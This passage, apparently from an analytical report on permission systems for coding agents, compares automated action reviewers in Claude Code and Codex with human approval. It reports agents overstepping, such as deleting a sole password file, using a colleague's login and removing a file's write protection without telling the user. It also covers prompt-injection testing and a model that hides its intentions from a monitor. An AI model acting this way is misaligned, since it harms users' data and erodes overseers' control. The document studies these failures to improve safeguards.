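The slower check removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. That trade is sensible for ordinary coding, where p is low, but looks worse for live data. If a needless block costs $5 and a harmful action costs $3,600 (the average estimated for case B), the fast check alone is better when p is above about 1 in 920.

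The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and a reviewer might miss a larger share of the overreach that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can probably help by stating precisely what they want, since the reviewer reads their messages.

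Even at a rate of 0.4%, blocks may not be rare in a long session. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included one. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but the figure includes needless blocks.

### Auto-review in Codex

In OpenAI's Codex, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex requests permission to act outside it, a separate Codex agent reviews the request in place of the user.

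According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact request. It can also run read-only commands to look things up, but rarely does. After a denial, the agent has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry.

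Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, each of the 720 reviewed actions would have interrupted a user. At $0.50 of the user's time per prompt, those interruptions would have cost $360, compared with $1.50 for the three questions that remained. OpenAI says interruptions fell by a factor of roughly 200 overall.

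In a separate sample from March 2026, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. If those users were approving by reflex, some of the requests may have deserved a refusal.

OpenAI uses invented cases to measure how often Auto-review misses actions it should deny. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overreach in these cases and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code or send data out. When OpenAI added other kinds of attack, including destructive deletions, the denial rate for injections fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious.

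Auto-review's 9.7% against auto mode's 17% doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because neither company has published results for both reviewers on the same overreach cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from real sessions. Its reviewer did better on invented cases, but those involved data leaks rather than overreach.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, because testers found that it had approved some commands it should have stopped. They also advise against relying on it to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make requests that look harmless, and Auto-review doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox.

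### Comparing the reviewer with people

The strongest evidence for auto mode is the experiment with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Its block rate also stayed about the same as sessions grew longer.

Even if developers guarding their own data would do better than the testers, that probably wouldn't account for such a large gap. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which favors a reviewer that looks for them. Real overreach is closer to ordinary work, and auto mode caught 83% of it. A careful person might match that, but nobody seems to have tested one on the 52 cases.

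Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

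This comparison is much weaker because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. A model also assigned the grades, and it may make mistakes, possibly different ones for the two modes.

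Users had also chosen their mode, and Anthropic had advised them in March not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to do. Some users with manual approval may have had a rule such as `python:*` that let the harmful command run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores such rules, so part of its advantage could come from that rather than from the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic could separate these effects by assigning the mode at random and grading a sample of all sessions.

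A reviewer's hit rate also matters less if a person makes the final decision on every action it flags. In Yan's simulated day, participants approved 46% of the overreach that the automated reviewer had flagged. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Auto mode and Auto-review reduce this problem by telling the agent to look for another way first and asking the user only when that fails.

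### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic hired two outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These figures don't estimate how often the reviewer misses attacks in normal use, because Apollo designed its attacks to make the reviewer fail.

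Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The reviewer accounts for little of the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models in bypass mode. Auto-review made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

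These results come from one test set, which Anthropic paid for. Ten runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% for scenarios of that kind. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the comparison may be out of date.

Independent researchers report a smaller benefit. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking development request could lead to harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm by only a quarter, from 19.7% without any approval to 14.8%. It also reduced the share that agents completed without harm, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

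These figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it. Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's reviewer model with one from OpenAI, and they ran the agent without approval in a different harness. In about a third of the tasks, the user explicitly asked for the dangerous action, so a reviewer that follows the user's wishes has reason to allow it. Wu and colleagues were also comparing auto mode with their own system.

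The explanation of the misses is still convincing. A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can't tell what a project's own scripts will do, and a user has the same problem.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot, runs the command in a container without network access, and gives the reviewer a short list of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. In one test, a command included a database migration but would also have dropped three tables. The list showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

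When Caper replaced the reviewer in Claude Code, with the same models, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so it would need a copy of the shop's live database to try a deletion safely.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the target or scope of an action unclear. Such requests are hard for any reviewer because the text it reads doesn't make clear what the user wanted.

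### The two cases again

If we assume that one review costs a cent in computing, we can apply the formula to a reviewer. This is a cautious estimate, since Wu and colleagues report a cost of about two cents for a whole task. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each of those blocks wastes $5, the blocks add an average of two cents per harmless action, for a total of three cents.

In case A, reviewing a read-only query still costs more than it saves, because so little can go wrong. But reviewing forty queries costs $1.20, compared with $20 for prompting the user. This changes the answer to the objection that users should be strict everywhere because they misjudge what is disposable. A reviewer that caught only a quarter of harmful actions would still pay for itself if one such afternoon in about 4,200 included a $20,000 mistake on live data. For prompts to pay for themselves,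 the mistake had to occur on one afternoon in 136. The analyst can therefore turn off her prompts for the clone and leave the reviewer on, in case she has overlooked something.

The next table uses the average loss of $3,600 for case B. The reviewer's lower hit rate, 0.25, is the reduction in harm that Wu and colleagues measured, and the higher rate, 0.83, is Anthropic's result for real overreach.

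| Who checks the deletion | d | Net value at p = 1 in 100 | Net value at p = 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, for twenty seconds | 0.136 | $4.40 | $244 |
| The reviewer, lower figure | 0.25 | $8.97 | $450 |
| The reviewer, higher figure | 0.83 | $29.85 | $1,494 |
| The manager, for five minutes | 0.80 | $21.30 | $1,433 |
| The reviewer (higher figure) and the manager for five minutes | 0.97 | $27.25 | $1,731 |

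At either hit rate, the reviewer does better than a quick glance. With a reviewer that catches 83%, the manager's five-minute check of the rows is also worth its $7.50 if p is above 1 in 65. For this command p is probably close to 1 in 2, so she should check. The last row of the table assumes that she and the reviewer miss different things, which may be too optimistic.

The 0.83 may also be too high for this deletion. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't have access to the customer table, so it can't tell that two people with the same e-mail address are a married couple. It might block the command anyway, because "clean up duplicate rows" doesn't clearly authorize an irreversible mass deletion. Claude might then ask the manager for permission, and she would again face a question she can answer only by reading the rows.

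### What the critics object to

Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he objects that an 89% block rate lets 11% of dangerous commands run. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Until then, he would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

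The arithmetic supports him when L is very large. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions reduces a 1% chance of disaster to 0.17%, which may still be too high for the shop's owner. A read-only login removes nearly all of that risk, if the task doesn't require the agent to delete anything.

Two surveys of permission systems object that users can't see or control how an automated reviewer makes decisions. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and a model that decides with little transparency or user control.

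Their clearest example is the Claude chatbot, which is separate from Claude Code. With a tool set to "Needs approval", it created an e-mail draft without asking, apparently because it had inferred permission from the user's request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. A user who relies on such a label believes she is making decisions that a model is making for her. Codex did better because users turn on Auto-review themselves, although they couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

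*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, covers 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins. It argues that users can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they can't see, or find out why it blocked something legitimate. It also argues that better models won't remove the need for people, because a request often leaves out facts that only the user knows. Case B fits this argument well if the manager knows the missing facts or takes the time to look them up.

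The survey found no product that relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. This claim about current practice is less well supported, because auto mode comes close to doing so for each shell command, although the user still has a role through permission rules and the return to manual approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI have answered part of the complaint. Both reviewers give the agent a reason when they block something, Claude Code can print its default rules, and OpenAI publishes its policy as open source. Users can edit both sets of rules. Still, a user can't tell from the rules how a model will apply them to her next command. She also sees only what the reviewer blocks, so she gets little evidence about what it misses.

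Users depend on the vendors for evidence about automated reviewers, because the vendors produced or paid for most of the favourable figures. These companies want users to let agents run for longer, and each chose its own test cases. Anthropic's August announcement reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The two positions are compatible if people read carefully when they know that a change is important, which the testers had no particular reason to do.

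### The current defaults

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview that Team customers had to switch on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced on 22 October that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps the next week on those plans, and that it would e-mail Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

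| Product | How a new session handles approvals by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.283 or later, in a terminal or VS Code | Auto mode on every plan |
| Earlier versions of Claude Code, from August 2026 | Auto mode on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode, from late October 2026 |
| Codex | Asks the user at the sandbox boundary; Auto-review was off by default in mid-2026 |

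A user or administrator who has set a different default keeps it. A project can't make the choice for them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores a repository's settings file if it sets auto mode, and starts in Manual mode if the file sets bypass mode.

The manager in case B may therefore never see a prompt before the deletion, unless she or her employer has changed the settings. She can get one without giving up auto mode by adding an ask rule for `psql`. Permission rules apply before the reviewer, so Claude Code would then stop and ask her before each command that starts with `psql`. The reviewer would still handle the rest, including any deletion inside `dedupe.py`, which the rule won't match.

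## When the agent itself should stop and ask

In case B, the agent could ask the manager in its own words whether two customers with the same e-mail address are always the same person. The question wouldn't depend on a permission rule matching the command, so the agent could ask it even if the deletion were inside `dedupe.py`, but nothing forces the agent to ask.

### Prompts, questions and two errors

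The harness forces a permission prompt, but the model chooses whether to ask a question. It can ask in ordinary text or through a question tool the harness provides.

A question can include facts that a permission prompt leaves out, such as the number of rows affected, and the agent can ask it before settling on a command. It also lets the user answer more precisely. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A reply like "Don't delete anything, just give me a list" rules out the whole approach.

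The agent can make two errors:

| | Little at stake | A lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | Needless question | Useful question |
| The agent goes ahead | Useful work | Overstep |

In case A, a needless question costs the analyst about $0.50 and makes her less attentive to later questions. In case B, going ahead without asking loses about $1,433, the value of a five-minute check by the manager when p = 1/2. The second error is far more expensive, but an agent that always asked would make the first one forty times in an afternoon.

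How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it tends to ask needlessly or to fail to ask when it should. *CLEAT* (2026) tests a trained agent on both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. If half the instructions were vague, it also asked needlessly on about 18% of the complete ones. Other methods with similar asking rates were much less accurate.

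### What Anthropic wants Claude to do

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Claude should behave. The document states that the risks of an overly cautious Claude are as real to Anthropic as the risks of a harmful one. By that standard, stopping to ask about every weather query would be a fault, even though asking could do no damage.

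The document generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, but it says rules make the most sense in three situations: when errors are very costly, when judgment may not be reliable enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Deleting data from a live customer database fits the first. It may also fit the third, because customers typed some of the text the agent will read and could use it to manipulate the agent. Whether it fits the second depends on how well models judge such cases, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

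According to *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions, Claude can freely take local, reversible actions such as editing files, but should check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. The stated reason is that pausing to confirm causes little inconvenience. That is true when the user is watching the terminal, but not during an overnight run. Anthropic didn't publish the copy, so it is weak evidence of what the current instructions contain.

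### How often agents overstep

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests that left room to do too much. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two trash files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the password file, and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

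The full test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with permission checks turned off. The table shows the share of runs with overreach for the three models that the researchers tried in every product:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
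| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as an "ask-to-continue" framework and the other three as permissive. OpenHands had the least overreach with every model and completed at least as many tasks as the others. However, the products also differ in their tools and their instructions to the model, so asking may explain only part of the difference. The overreach rates are also probably somewhat high, because two people who relabelled 50 of the runs confirmed only 19 of the 25 that the scoring program had counted as overreach.

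A separate test measured how much it helps if the user states what the agent may do. It ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, each with and without text setting out the limits of the user's consent. Removing that text raised overreach from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers had picked these scenarios by hand. In the 500-scenario set, which also varied the wording, files and other details, stating the limits lowered overreach with GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 percentage points. Stating them is still worthwhile because it takes only a sentence, but it won't reliably prevent overreach.

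These scenarios were artificial, so an agent might behave differently in the middle of real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started from 100 real Claude Code sessions. The study cut each session off partway through and had one model continue it by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. Three other models (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) each played the agent in three scenarios per session, for a total of 900 audits.

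| Scenario | What counted as an overstep | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | The agent changes files | 6–31% |
| The user's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The task requires editing a write-protected file | The agent gets around the protection | 87–94% |

The rate for the protected file is less alarming than it looks, because the agent could reasonably have taken the protection for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against changing read-only files, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits. For the first two models, the main problem was apparently a lack of information that they could have gotten by asking.

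One run without the rule is harder to excuse. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a setting meant to protect the file, but removed it and kept working for about sixty messages without asking the user or restoring the protection.

The other two rates need adjustment. A human check of ten audits suggested that nearly half of the file changes counted in the "how" and "why" scenario affected only comments or notes. In some of the login audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so agents that find one probably use it more often than the table shows. None of the models was Claude, and no commands actually ran.

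### Agents notice unclear targets more than high stakes

Whether a question is useful depends on both p and L. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents respond to. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service, for a total of 2,208. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system. The files and tools stayed the same, and the agents could act without confirmation.

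Across five combinations of product and model, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of runs, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than necessary. Among only the runs where they acted, the rate was 56% to 68%.

Agents did the most damage when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended safely, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but they usually picked a plausible target and went ahead.

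Agents acted about as often when a mistake would stay contained (65.5% of runs) as when it would affect a shared or live system (64.0%). Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the combination that asked most often, asked in 42.0% of the contained runs and 47.1% of the shared or live ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a dangerous action with a clear target does not.

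This fits the formula poorly, because the agents responded to some signs that p was high but hardly at all to L. In case B, the agent has the table's name and a rule for choosing rows, so no information seems to be missing. Agents like these would probably delete the rows without asking, even though L is thousands of times higher than in case A. But the test used small models such as Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and larger or newer ones may respond more to L.

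The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues think this is because Codex gives the model a dedicated way to ask, and they recommend that other products add one. Their results suggest this won't be enough, because the model overstepped about equally often in both products (32.6% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode) and finished fewer jobs safely in Codex. The extra questions apparently came mostly in runs where it wouldn't have overstepped.

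*LHAW* (2026) similarly concludes that, on longer tasks, current agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

### Where in a task a question belongs

The timing of a question also affects its value. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat timing as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents. The participants typically checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo everything from that point.

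Each part of this pattern takes time, so we can calculate when a check is worthwhile. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j. If the time per step is constant, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) · R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [(m − i) · t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) · t_redo + R(m − 1)]

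The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur, from i + 1 to j. R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish after the user confirms step k. R is zero after the final check, so a program can work backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from every step.

If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time. Suppose the agent makes an error at step 3, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo eight steps. If she also checks after step 5, it has to redo only three, which saves 100 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes.

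Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. People preferred the intermediate checks by 39 to 7, with two undecided.

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error occurred early and by 2% when it occurred in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it occurred late. So if the agent is unsure what the user wants, it should ask near the beginning, before it does work based on a wrong assumption.

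The study probably overstates the benefit for a reliable agent, because six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, ten steps would all succeed about 90% of the time, and most intermediate checks would find nothing wrong.

The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a failed step. That holds for a shopping cart, but not for a leaked file or a deletion that nobody notices for two weeks. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In case B, the best time to ask is after the agent has read enough to describe the consequences, such as how many rows it would delete, but before its first write, since the damage may already be done after that.

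### The two cases as conversations

In case A, the analyst asks, "Which stations have the most gaps?" This is slightly unclear because a gap could mean an empty temperature, a missing-value code, or a day with no reading at all. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents, sorts responses to unclear requests into three kinds: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the problem.

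Here the agent should state its assumption and proceed. It runs the query and replies, "I counted empty temperatures and the value −9999, which seems to mean 'missing' in this dataset. Station 4417 has the most gaps, with 2,310. I haven't counted days with no reading at all." The analyst answers, "Add those too," and has the new result a few seconds later.

Asking first would have delayed an answer that the user could correct just as easily afterwards. But if the agent had given her only the station and the number, she might not have realised that the count left something out. The agent should state its assumption in the reply, because she is unlikely to look for it in the query. Asking first would make sense if the query took hours or cost $100 to run.

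In case B, the manager says, "Clean up the duplicate customers." The agent starts with queries that only read. It checks which database it is connected to, counts the matching rows, compares the names and looks for linked orders. Then it asks once:

"I'm connected to the shop's live database, where 300 customer entries share an e-mail address with a newer entry. In 240 cases the names match too, but in 60 they don't, so those may be different people. Deleting an entry also deletes its orders, so I suggest moving the orders of the 240 to the newer entries before deleting the old ones, and leaving the 60 alone. I would first save a copy of all the affected rows and test that I can restore it. I haven't changed anything yet. Should I go ahead with the 240?"

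The manager replies, "Yes, merge the 240 with matching names, but don't touch the other 60."

The question includes the target, the number of rows and how to undo the action, so it also shows whether the action is reversible, which practitioners want to see. The manager doesn't have to work out what a line of code will do, and she learns about the 60 customers without searching for them. She can also check a few of the 240 herself in case the agent made a mistake in the comparison.

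The user's reply repeats what she has agreed to. This is useful in auto mode because the automated reviewer receives her messages but not the agent's question.

The agent doesn't need to ask again before each of the 240 changes, because people stop reading prompts that appear so often. It should ask again if the facts change, for example if the count rises to 400 or the database blocks a deletion.

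### When the agent misjudges its setting

A serious objection to relying on the agent to ask is that it is least likely to do so when a question would be most valuable. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy, as happened at PocketOS, sees no reason to ask before deleting from it.

Suppose an agent asks before 95% of harmful writes to databases it recognises as live, but before only 5% of those to live databases it mistakes for test copies. If harmful writes are split evenly between the two groups, it asks before 50% of them. Training it to ask every time it recognises a live database would raise this only to 52.5%. To do much better, it has to recognise live databases more often or ask even when it sees no danger.

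A fixed rule can achieve the second. The user could tell the agent to ask before its first write to any database and to include the address, read from the connection itself. The agent then has to look up the address instead of assuming it, and the user has a chance to notice if it is wrong. If she needs twenty seconds to answer, catches 13.6% of mistakes, and loses an average of $3,600 on each one she misses, the question is worth asking if more than about one session in 930 includes a harmful write to a live database that the agent mistook for a copy.

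But the rule works only if the agent follows it. Two of the three models in Lim and Neo's audits followed a written rule every time, and the third broke it in 13% of audits. An attacker could also plant text telling the agent not to ask, and a model with a harmful goal of its own would have reason to stay quiet. In all these cases, whether the user is asked depends on the same model whose mistake or misbehaviour the question is supposed to prevent.

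The user therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's judgment alone when a mistake would be serious. In case B, the manager can start the agent with a read-only login and give it write access once she has answered its question.
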